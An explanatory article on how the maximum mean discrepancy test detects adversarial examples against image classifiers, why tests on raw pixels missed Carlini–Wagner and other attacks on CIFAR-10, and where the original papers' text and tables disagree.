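# Why maximum mean discrepancy tests on raw inputs miss some adversarial attacks, and how detectors came to use internal representations

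## What are adversarial examples, and how does the maximum mean discrepancy test work?

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify them. The standard case is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but receives a different label from the model. Researchers have tried to build models that classify such inputs correctly, but this proved hard, so they have also looked for ways to detect and reject them.

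If adversarial examples differ systematically from ordinary inputs, a batch of them is a sample from a different distribution, which a statistical test might detect. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied one such test, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, to the raw inputs of several models. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that on images the test missed a stronger attack, even though that attack wasn't designed to evade it. Later detectors mostly compare the values a network computes internally rather than pixels.

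### Classifiers and small perturbations

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. A greyscale image from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 intensities, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers.

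A neural network transforms this list in stages, or layers. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the usual arrangement in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds an offset to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The numbers at an earlier layer are an internal representation of the image, which many papers call features. The penultimate layer is the one just before the layer that produces the class scores.

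Take a clean input x, one that nobody has altered to mislead the model, and suppose the classifier assigns it to class l. An adversarial example is an input x′ close to x that the classifier assigns to a different class. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong class.

"Close" needs a measure, and the literature mostly uses three:

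- L0 counts how many pixels have changed.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel.

These measures can rank perturbations very differently. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST digit gives a perturbation with L0 size 784, L2 size 2.8 and L∞ size 0.1. Turning one black pixel white gives a perturbation of size 1 by all three measures. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller by L0 and L2 but ten times larger by L∞. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

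In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a weighted sum to explain why a tiny perturbation can change a model's answer. Suppose a model computes w · x, where w is a list of n weights with average magnitude m. If every input number shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n. With thousands of input numbers, shifts too small to notice add up to a large change in the output. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

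Attackers find the right shifts by computing how the loss, a measure of the model's error, changes with each pixel. Engineers use the same calculus in training to compute how the loss changes with each weight. Three attacks appear often in the literature on detection.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).
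- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, starts from a random point near x and repeats a smaller step of this kind many times, pulling the result back inside the permitted distance after each step.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, works out how each input number affects each class score and changes only the few that push hardest towards the target class.

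The three attacks change the pixels in quite different ways. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM changed essentially the whole image and raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. JSMA succeeded against an MNIST network 97.10% of the time while altering an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. A detector that works on raw pixels therefore has far less evidence to use against JSMA.

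### What a detector judges, and what the attacker knows

The MMD test is a batch detector, which judges a set of inputs as a whole, unlike a single-input detector, which gives a verdict on each input separately. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that one example is not enough to estimate a distribution, so the defender must first collect a sufficiently large batch. From an alarm, the defender then learns that someone is attacking, but not which inputs are adversarial. They compare the test to an intrusion detection system and propose a separate method for identifying individual adversarial inputs.

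In practice, a batch detector would monitor a model's incoming queries. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who keeps a reference set of clean inputs, collects queries in a window, and runs the test each time the window fills or slides forward. The defender can then send a suspicious window to a human or apply a more resource-intensive defence.

Any claim about a detector also depends on how much the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers:

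| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Unaware that it exists | Attacks the classifier alone |
| Limited-knowledge | Knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data | Trains a substitute, attacks that, and hopes the result carries over |
| Perfect-knowledge | Knows everything, including the parameters | Optimises against classifier and detector together |

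The zero-knowledge attack is non-adaptive, while in the other two, which are adaptive, the attacker builds inputs to fool both the classifier and a known detector. The attacker typically does this by writing a new loss function that penalises both detection and correct classification. Carlini and Wagner stress that the choice of loss matters a great deal, and that the obvious choice often makes a defence look stronger than it is.

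Non-adaptive attacks are the easiest test for a detector. If a detector misses one, an attacker can defeat it without devising an adaptive attack. Catching non-adaptive attacks is little evidence that a detector would also catch attacks by someone who knows of the defence. The pixel-based MMD test failed against non-adaptive attacks in 2017.

### The two-sample problem

A two-sample test compares a clean reference set X, containing m inputs drawn from a distribution p, with a suspect batch Y, containing n inputs drawn from a distribution q. The null hypothesis is that p = q, meaning the suspect batch comes from the same distribution as the clean data. The alternative is that p ≠ q. The tester computes a single number from the two samples, called the test statistic. If it exceeds a threshold, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and flags the batch.

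Since both samples are finite, the test can go wrong in two ways. It can raise the alarm on clean data, a Type I error, and the probability of this is the false-alarm rate. Or it can stay silent when the distributions do differ, a Type II error. The tester fixes the level α in advance, as an upper limit on the false-alarm rate; 0.05 is the common choice. Test power is the probability of an alarm when p and q really differ, that is, one minus the probability of a Type II error. (Readers who go back to the primary source on MMD should know that its sentence defining power attaches the word to the probability of wrongly *accepting* p = q. The usual meaning is the opposite, and later work on detection follows the usual meaning.)

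A test's failure to reject is weaker evidence than a rejection. If the test has low power, the two distributions may be identical, or they may differ in a way that the test cannot detect from this many inputs. The test had failed to tell adversarial images from clean ones, so Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* whether the two kinds of data come from different distributions at all.

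The alarm means only that the distributions differ, which can result from an attack or from a harmless change in the incoming data.

### From a kernel to a distance between distributions

The primary source for the MMD test is Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. Their starting point is a function f that assigns a number to every possible input. Average f over p, average it over q, and take the difference. If some f gives different averages, the distributions differ. MMD is the largest such difference over a chosen class of functions:

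MMD(p, q) = the maximum, over all f in the class, of (average of f under p − average of f under q).

The choice of function class is a compromise. If the class contains every bounded continuous function, MMD is zero only when p = q, as a tester wants. But a class that large is useless with finite data, because it contains a wiggly function that separates almost any two samples, even when both came from the same distribution. Gretton and colleagues used a kernel to build a class rich enough to expose any difference between p and q, but restricted enough that estimates from samples converge quickly.

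A kernel k(x, y) scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance and σ is the bandwidth. The score is 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and σ sets how far apart they can be and still count as similar. The permitted functions are weighted combinations of such similarity bumps, with a cap on their overall size. The technical name for the space they live in is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and the cap keeps the functions smooth.

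With this class the maximisation has an exact solution, and nobody has to search for the best f. Define the mean embedding of p as the function

μ_p(t) = the average of k(x, t) over inputs x drawn from p.

The function μ_p gives the average similarity between each point t and draws from p. It is a smoothed representation of p, high where p puts much of its probability. The function μ_q does the same for q. Gretton and colleagues prove that MMD is the distance between these two functions in the norm defined by the kernel, so MMD² = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖².

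The function that attains the maximum is proportional to μ_p − μ_q, and Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function because it shows where the distributions differ. They illustrate it with a Gaussian distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The two have the same mean and variance, so comparing those would not distinguish them. The witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more probability, and positive in between.

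Multiplying out the squared distance leaves only average similarities:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from p, and y and y′ independent draws from q. Put in words, MMD² is the similarity within the first distribution, plus the similarity within the second, minus twice the similarity between them. If the two are the same distribution, the three averages are equal and everything cancels.

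Whether an MMD of zero implies that two distributions are identical depends on the kernel. With the plain dot product, k(x, y) = x · y, the MMD is the distance between the two means, so it is zero for any two distributions with the same mean, however else they differ. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects differences in variance, but it cannot separate distributions whose means and variances both match. A kernel is called characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, which makes the MMD zero if and only if p = q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic for any bandwidth.

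This guarantee explains much of MMD's appeal for detecting attacks, since a defender doesn't need to know in advance what trace an attack leaves. But the guarantee applies to the full distributions p and q, and a defender has only a finite sample from each.

### Estimating MMD and setting the threshold

To estimate MMD² from samples, replace each average over a distribution with an average over the data. Gretton and colleagues give an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average over repeated samples:

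MMD²ᵤ = (1 / m(m−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1 / n(n−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2 / mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums run over pairs of different points (i ≠ j) within each sample, and the third runs over all pairs across the samples. The first two leave out i = j because every point has similarity 1 with itself, and including those terms would inflate the similarity within each sample. Without them, the estimate can be negative even though the true MMD² cannot. Gretton and colleagues also define a biased version, which keeps the self-comparisons and is never negative. Both versions require comparing every point with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of inputs.

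One way to set the threshold for an alarm is to use a mathematical bound that holds for any distribution. For two samples of size m and a kernel that never exceeds 1, a level-0.05 test from the paper raises the alarm when the biased estimate of MMD exceeds about 3.45 × √(2/m). This threshold is safe but very cautious. With a Gaussian kernel, the biased estimate cannot exceed √2, about 1.41, so with fewer than 12 inputs in each sample the test can never raise the alarm, no matter how different the samples are. At 50 inputs per sample, the threshold is still 0.69, about half the largest possible value.

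The permutation test gets a tighter threshold from the data. It pools the two samples, randomly splits the points into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the statistic for the new groups, repeating the split many times. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "suspect" are arbitrary, so the real division is no more likely than the others to yield a large value. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the real one's. Raising the alarm only when the p-value is at most 0.05 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 0.05.

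To work through the calculation by hand, take {0, 1} as the reference sample and {2, 3} as the suspect sample, and use a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. Points at distance 1 have similarity exp(−1/2) = 0.6065, points at distance 2 have exp(−2) = 0.1353, and points at distance 3 have exp(−9/2) = 0.0111.

Each sample contains a single pair, at distance 1, so the similarity within each is 0.6065. Between the samples there are four pairs: 0 and 2, 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 1 and 3. Their similarities are 0.1353, 0.0111, 0.6065 and 0.1353, with an average of 0.2221. The estimate is therefore

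0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.2221 ≈ 0.77.

There are only two other ways to split these four points into two pairs:

| Split | Similarity within first pair | Similarity within second pair | Average similarity between pairs | Estimated MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} (the real one) | 0.6065 | 0.6065 | 0.2221 | 0.77 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.1353 | 0.1353 | 0.4577 | −0.64 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.0111 | 0.6065 | 0.3709 | −0.12 |

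The real split has the largest value of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. It can't be any smaller, because there are only three splits and the real one is always counted. A test on these four points therefore can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, however far apart the two pairs are.

With three points in each sample, there are 10 possible splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four in each, there are 35 splits and the minimum is about 0.029, so two samples of equal size need at least four points each to trigger an alarm at the 0.05 level. The number of splits grows rapidly with sample size, so testers use a large random selection of them, and Grosse and colleagues used 10,000.

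Software may give different figures from these, depending on which formula it uses. Gao and colleagues use a common variant for samples of equal size, which omits the comparison between the i-th point of one sample and the i-th point of the other. On these four points it gives 0.60 or 0.94, depending on how the points are numbered, and the average of the two is 0.77. The difference between the formulas shrinks as the samples grow.

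The permutation test assumes that the points within each sample are independent, but attackers have no reason to meet that condition. Gao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes several adversarial versions of one photograph. These versions are nearly identical, so a shuffled split of the points no longer behaves like the original split, and the false-alarm rate can exceed the limit the test is supposed to guarantee.

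### Energy distance is an MMD too

Alongside MMD, Grosse and colleagues measured a second quantity, energy distance. Statisticians developed it separately, and it uses plain distances where MMD uses similarities:

energy distance = 2 × average ‖x − y‖ − average ‖x − x′‖ − average ‖y − y′‖.

Grosse and colleagues describe it as a special case of MMD in which "one does not apply any kernel". The first half of that description is right. The second half holds only in the sense that nobody has to choose a kernel, because the formula already contains one. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that energy distance equals exactly twice the squared MMD for the kernel

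k(x, y) = ½ (‖x − z₀‖ + ‖y − z₀‖ − ‖x − y‖),

where z₀ is any fixed reference point. The one condition is that the average distances be finite, which pixel values between 0 and 1 always satisfy.

The theorem holds for the same four points. The average distance between {0, 1} and {2, 3} is 2, and the distance within each pair is 1, so the estimated energy distance is 2 × 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. With z₀ = 0, the kernel formula gives the smaller of x and y for non-negative numbers. The similarity is 0 within the first pair and 2 within the second, and the four similarities between the pairs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average ½. So MMD² = 0 + 2 − 2 × ½ = 1, which is half the energy distance.

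Energy distance, like MMD with a characteristic kernel, is zero only when the distributions are equal. It has no bandwidth to tune, but the distances can be raised to a power, and that power must be chosen. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that any power above 0 and up to 2 yields a valid kernel, that the usual energy distance uses power 1, and that other powers can give a more powerful test. At power 2, with z₀ at the origin, the kernel becomes the dot product, and the test compares only the means. As detection methods, energy distance and Gaussian MMD are therefore the same test with different kernels, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests.

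### What consistency promises

A test is consistent if its false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level while its power approaches 1 as the samples grow without limit. Gretton and colleagues prove that their MMD tests are consistent. Grosse and colleagues used this property to argue that adversarial examples can be detected. They reasoned that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would classify them correctly, and that a consistent test will detect any difference given enough examples.

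The second step is correct, but it depends on the word "enough". Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how p and q differ. Suppose a test uses m inputs. They draw m² inputs from p and let q be the distribution that picks from those m² at random, with replacement. This q differs from p because it can only produce those m² inputs. Yet m draws from q are more often than not all different, and in that case they are ordinary draws from p, so no test can detect a difference. (The paper puts the probability of this above 0.63. Direct calculation gives a value that falls towards e^(−1/2), about 0.61, as m grows, but the argument still holds.) Building q from a larger set makes it as hard to detect as one likes. A larger sample would eventually reveal the repeats, but one can always make the set too large for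 any given sample size.

Real attacks differ from this urn example, and some are easy to detect. But the example shows that consistency alone is never enough to determine how many inputs the test needs. Grosse and colleagues recognised this and hypothesised that a bounded, preferably small, number of examples would be enough, which they left to experiment to test.

The smallest distance between mean embeddings that the MMD test can detect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs. An attack that moves the mean embedding half as far therefore needs about four times as many inputs for the same chance of detection, and one that moves it a tenth as far needs about a hundred times as many. The kernel determines how this distance is measured, so the choice of bandwidth changes the power of the test, though it doesn't affect the "if and only if" guarantee. Gretton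 and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between the pooled points, which they called a heuristic.

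## What did the first tests on raw inputs catch, and which attacks did they miss?

In 2017 Grosse and colleagues ran the MMD test on images, Android applications and medical data. It detected almost every attack they tried, using batches of 10 to 100 inputs. Later that year Carlini and Wagner ran the test on images made with a stronger attack, and it did not detect them, even with 10,000 images.

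### The argument that the distributions must differ

Grosse and colleagues claimed that adversarial examples must differ in distribution from the training data. Their argument distinguishes two distributions for each class, the real one and the one the model learns. The training images are drawn from the real distribution, but the model learns only an imperfect approximation of it because the training set is finite. An attacker looks for an input that really belongs to the class but doesn't fit the learned distribution. Grosse and colleagues reasoned that if the input did fit, the model would classify it correctly.

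A model's error on an input does not show that the input was altered or came from a different distribution than the training data. Models misclassify some clean test images, which come from the same source as the training images. The decision tree that Grosse and colleagues trained on MNIST had an accuracy of 67.4%, so it misclassified nearly one in three clean digits.

Comparing error rates fixes the argument. Their neural network classified 99.2% of clean MNIST digits correctly, whereas a successful attack makes a network misclassify nearly every image. Images that the network gets wrong therefore make up 0.8% of the clean distribution and almost all of the attacker's, so the two distributions must differ. But detecting this difference requires the correct labels, and anyone who has them doesn't need a detector. The MMD test compares pixels, and the difference in error rates doesn't establish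 how far apart the two distributions are in pixels.

The argument also doesn't match the test. It contrasts adversarial examples with the learned distribution, which exists only in the model, while the test compares them with training images, which come from the real distribution. Grosse and colleagues hold that adversarial examples are "consistent with" the real distribution, so even if the argument is correct, it does not establish that the two samples in the test differ.

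The question therefore had to be tested by experiment, but Grosse and colleagues noted that their experiments could establish only a limited amount because they could observe only a small number of examples and test only existing attacks.

### How Grosse and colleagues ran the test

Grosse and colleagues used three sets of data:

- MNIST, the handwritten digits.
- DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android applications, 5,560 of them malicious. Each feature is 0 or 1. The full set has 545,333 features, which they cut to 955 to make the attacks faster.
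- MicroRNA, medical data on 3,966 samples of blood serum, 1,280 of them from breast cancer patients. They kept five real-valued measurements per sample.

They attacked neural networks with FGSM and JSMA, and used separate attacks designed for linear support vector machines (SVMs) and decision trees. A linear SVM separates classes with flat boundaries. The SVM attack pushes an input straight towards the other side of a boundary, which produces a perturbation similar to FGSM's. A decision tree checks one feature after another until it reaches a labelled end point, called a leaf. The decision-tree attack finds the nearest leaf with a different label and changes the feature where the paths to the two leaves split, repeating this until the tree misclassifies the input. On MNIST it changes about one pixel, compared with 16 to 20 for JSMA.

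The attacks were free to change any feature. Nobody checked, for example, whether an altered Android application would still run.

For each test, they drew a batch of adversarial examples and a batch of clean data, computed the biased estimate of MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and resampled the data 10,000 times to obtain a p-value. They rejected the null hypothesis when the p-value fell below 0.05. They ran every test 200 times on fresh random batches and counted an attack as "confidently detected" only if all 200 runs rejected. This standard is strict, because 200 rejections in 200 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a test power of at least 98.5%.

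Only batch sizes of 10, 50, 100 and 500 appear in the results, so an entry of 50 probably means "more than 10 and at most 50".

On clean batches, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time at every batch size. A test at the 0.05 level does this by design, so the result mainly confirms that Grosse and colleagues had calibrated the test properly, though they read it as showing that the test confidently identifies clean data.

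The first tests were designed to use raw inputs because a test that doesn't use the model works with any model, and a defender can run it before the inputs reach the model.

### What the test caught

These are the smallest batches at which all 200 runs raised the alarm:

| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | Missed, even with 500 |
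| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | Not run | 50 |

Some of these successes are less impressive than others. DREBIN's features are all 0 or 1, but FGSM and the SVM attack add fractions to them, which Grosse and colleagues point out makes both attacks easy to detect on this dataset. A program that checks for values other than 0 or 1 would catch each altered application individually, while the MMD test needed up to 50 applications to detect FGSM. On MicroRNA, JSMA changed most of the input, three of the five measurements.

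The MNIST result for FGSM also involves a large perturbation, ε = 0.275, which shifts pixels by more than a quarter of the range from black to white.

The better evidence for the test comes from JSMA and the decision-tree attack on DREBIN. Both changed about two of the 955 features, and the test needed only 50 applications to detect them. However, any change to a binary feature is the largest that feature allows, while a pixel can change by a small amount.

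The test clearly failed on only one attack, the decision-tree attack on MNIST. Under the strict standard, an attack could count as missed even if the test raised an alarm in 199 of 200 runs, but Grosse and colleagues state that the test cannot detect this attack.

They had seen the likely reason before testing any hypotheses, when they measured how far each kind of altered digit lay from the training digits, averaging over sets of 1,000 images. The first row gives the baseline, the distance between clean training and test digits.

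| Change to the MNIST digits | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean test digits) | 0.105 | 130.85 |
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel | 0.100 | 130.71 |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels | 0.140 | 137.63 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.90 |
| SVM attack, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.32 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 213.97 |
| Mirror image | 0.306 | 135.00 |
| Gaussian blur, 4 pixels | 1.021 | 128.52 |
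| Subsampling, 45 pixels | 2.159 | 102.70 |

The numbers are not on the usual scale, so they are useful only for comparison within a column. With a standard Gaussian kernel, MMD cannot exceed √2 and its square cannot exceed 2, but one MMD entry is 2.159. The energy distance between two clean samples should be close to zero, but here it is about 131.

Digits from the decision-tree attack had an MMD of 0.100 from the training digits, slightly lower than the 0.105 for clean test digits. Grosse and colleagues give no variances, so the difference is probably not meaningful, but either way the MMD showed no sign of the attack. JSMA changed the MMD only a little, and of the attacks on neural networks, it took the most images to detect.

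The last three rows involve no attack. Grosse and colleagues included them for scale. All three have a higher MMD than the weaker version of FGSM, and two of them, blurring and subsampling, have a higher MMD than every attack.

Grosse and colleagues write that blur significantly raises only the energy distance, but in their table it raises the MMD about tenfold and slightly lowers the energy distance. The table also shows that subsampling raises the MMD twentyfold and lowers the energy distance by a fifth. The two measures differ only in their kernel, so the choice of kernel can determine whether a measure detects a change.

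### Testing one class at a time

A batch of digits mixes ten classes, and that variety can mask a small shift. Grosse and colleagues therefore tried comparing one class at a time, hoping to need fewer inputs. They sorted the adversarial examples in two ways: by the class of the clean input each was made from, and by the class the model wrongly predicted.

Here too the text contradicts the table. According to the text, sorting by the predicted class works better, and sorting by the original class fails completely for decision trees on MNIST. The table shows the reverse:

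| Attack on MNIST | Sorted by original class | Sorted by predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 50 | 100 |
| SVM attack | 10 | 10 |
| Decision-tree attack | 50 | Missed, even with 500 |

The results for DREBIN and MicroRNA follow the same pattern. Sorting by the predicted class never needs fewer inputs in the table. Someone may have swapped the column labels, in which case the text would be right.

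The disagreement matters because a defender knows which class the model predicts but not the original class, which is the correct answer. If the table is right, no defender could run the version of the test that caught the one-pixel attack with 50 digits.

Even when inputs are sorted by class, the test gives a result only for a batch. Grosse and colleagues also tried the kernel test and other simple outlier detectors on single inputs, but many of these did not work with so many dimensions. They therefore trained the classifier itself to recognise adversarial examples by adding an extra output class for them.

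They concluded from these results that the test is less likely to detect attacks that change few features or change features only slightly. They also considered attackers who adapt by diluting the batch with clean inputs or combining several attacks. They did not try an attack that uses optimisation to minimise the total change.

### An attack that looks for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner had already published such an attack in August 2016 to defeat defensive distillation, a training procedure meant to make any neural network more robust. They developed the attack by comparing many possible designs, and they urged anyone building a defence to test it against an attack this strong. Grosse and colleagues cite that work but ran their test only on the four attacks above.

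The attack comes in three versions, one for each way of measuring a perturbation. In their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version. The attacker chooses a target class t and then uses gradient descent, which improves an input by many small steps, to find the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is a penalty for failing to fool the classifier:

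ℓ(x′) = max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ).

Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a 4 as a 9. The logit for "4" starts at 8, the highest of all, and the logit for "9" starts at 5, so the penalty is 3. As the attack changes the image, the penalty shrinks, reaching zero when the two logits are equal.

The parameter κ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. With κ = 0, the penalty cannot fall below zero. Once it reaches zero, only the size of the perturbation matters, so the attack settles on an image that the network just barely classifies as a 9. With κ = 5, the penalty keeps falling until the logit for "9" exceeds the next-highest logit by 5, which makes the mistake more confident but usually takes a larger perturbation.

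The constant c sets the trade-off between the two terms. If c is too small, the optimization leaves the image nearly unchanged, and the network still classifies it as a 4. If c is too large, the size of the perturbation hardly affects the optimization, and the result is far from the original. The attack finds a suitable value by binary search, narrowing the range according to whether each attempt succeeds.

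Carlini and Wagner stress that the penalty must use logits, not the class scores that softmax produces. The best value of c is roughly one divided by the size of the penalty's gradient. Class scores vary by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no single c suits the whole search, while logits usually vary by only about one. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey of detectors by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), mistakenly calls the quantity in this formula the softmax.

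The survey also explains that the attack keeps each pixel within its valid range, between 0 and 1, by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w instead of the pixel itself.

FGSM applies the full ε even when a smaller perturbation would cause the misclassification. On MNIST with ε = 0.275, its perturbation can reach an L2 size of 28 × 0.275 = 7.7. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had an average L2 size of 2.05 against an undefended MNIST network and 0.169 against an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

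### The MMD test against the Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner first ran the MMD test on images from a zero-knowledge attack. With 100 MNIST images, the test did not reject the null hypothesis, although that many had been enough to catch both FGSM and JSMA. On CIFAR-10, it failed to detect the attack even with all 10,000 images in the test set.

By the square-root rule, a batch of 10,000 should reveal a distance about ten times smaller than a batch of 100 would.

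The attack was not adapted to the test. Its objective contains no MMD term and no reward for resembling clean images as a group. It alters one image at a time, and its inventors published it to break a different defence. It got past the detector only because it changed each image very little. Carlini and Wagner were not surprised by the result, since the test works directly on pixel values.

Carlini and Wagner appear to describe the permutation test the wrong way round. In their description, a shuffle counts towards flagging a batch when the shuffled sets have a larger MMD than the original sets, so the test would flag the batches that most resemble clean data. Gao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both give the correct rule, which at the 0.05 level is to flag a batch when the original MMD exceeds about 95% of the shuffled values. Carlini and Wagner do treat p > 0.05 as a failure to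 detect, so the mistake is probably in their wording and not in their calculation.

Carlini and Wagner describe the experiment in only a few lines. They report batch sizes and outcomes but no power curve, so readers cannot tell how often the test would detect an attack as the batch or the perturbation grows. They also do not vary the kernel's bandwidth, so it is unclear whether MMD is weak on pixels in general or the bandwidth was poorly chosen.

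Failure to reject also leaves open whether the distributions are the same, so it does not refute the claim by Grosse and colleagues that they differ. This matters because they describe the test mainly as a tool for studying how adversarial examples are distributed, and only secondarily as a defence. The result does show that a small batch is not always enough to reveal a difference, and that the test, in the form they used, does not protect against a capable attacker. In a later version of their paper, they added a footnote accepting that optimisation-based attacks get through, while noting that these take more computation.

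### The blank border of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner concluded from the contrast between the two image collections that MNIST is much easier to protect than CIFAR-10. They found one reason when they examined another early raw-pixel detector, by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel.

That detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns called components. The first component captures the direction in which the images vary most, the second captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so there are 784 components, and clean digits hardly vary along the last ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial examples have unusually large weights on these late components.

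Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on MNIST with their own attack. They averaged the absolute weight of each component over many images and again found no difference in the first components and a large difference in the last. The detector caught their attack on MNIST as long as the attacker didn't try to evade it.

They traced the difference to pixels at the borders of the images. The makers of MNIST placed each digit in the middle of a larger blank square, so the edges are almost always black. The top two rows of pixels are entirely zero in 99.9% of images, as are the two leftmost and two rightmost columns, and the bottom row is zero in 99%. The last 74 components consist almost entirely of these border pixels. Together they account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images, and even that is above zero only because of rounding errors. Attacks often change border pixels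 because nothing in their design prevents it, and any such change shows up in those components. Among the first 710 components, the difference between clean and adversarial digits nearly disappeared.

So the detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner did the equivalent by restricting their attack to the early principal components, and the resulting images passed the detector.

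The same blank border may have helped the MMD test, although neither team checked this. The rows and columns that Carlini and Wagner list contain 184 of the 784 pixels, or 23% of the image. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a border pixel with even a slight influence on the loss changes by the full ε, the same as a pixel in the middle of the digit. A batch of FGSM digits would then have grey specks where clean digits are black, and a kernel that compares whole images would register them. If so, part of the test's success with FGSM came from how MNIST was constructed. Similarly, FGSM added fractions to DREBIN's binary features, which are never fractional in clean data.

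Carlini and Wagner advise against judging any defence on MNIST alone. They found that some detectors previously tested only on MNIST were useless on CIFAR-10, where they could not detect even FGSM.

### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in 2021, with more attacks and far more repetitions. They used the MMD test with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, as in the 2017 studies, and six attacks:

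- FGSM.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps.
- PGD.
- AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.
- A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.
- Square, which never uses the model's gradients and relies only on the scores that it returns.

They limited the perturbations to an L∞ size between 6/255 and 20/255 (about 0.024 to 0.078) and kept only adversarial images whose originals the classifier had labelled correctly. For each setting, they tested 100 random batches, with a standard batch size of 500 images, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

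The test failed on all six attacks, and Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion as Carlini and Wagner. Gao and colleagues show the test's power only in graphs, without exact figures.

The failure on FGSM is the most informative, because Grosse and colleagues had detected FGSM on MNIST with 50 images. The perturbation on MNIST was 3.5 to 12 times as large, and MNIST images have the blank border. Either difference might explain the different results, but neither study tested them separately.

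The test also missed FGSM, which shifts essentially every pixel value by the full permitted amount, so an attack can evade the test without searching for the smallest possible change. The version of the Carlini–Wagner attack in this study likewise worked within a fixed L∞ limit, whereas the original searches for the smallest L2 change that succeeds.

Gao and colleagues also measured false alarms. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the Gaussian-kernel test flagged 4.7% of clean batches, close to the intended 5%. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, it flagged only 1.5%, so the test was more conservative than necessary and lost some power.

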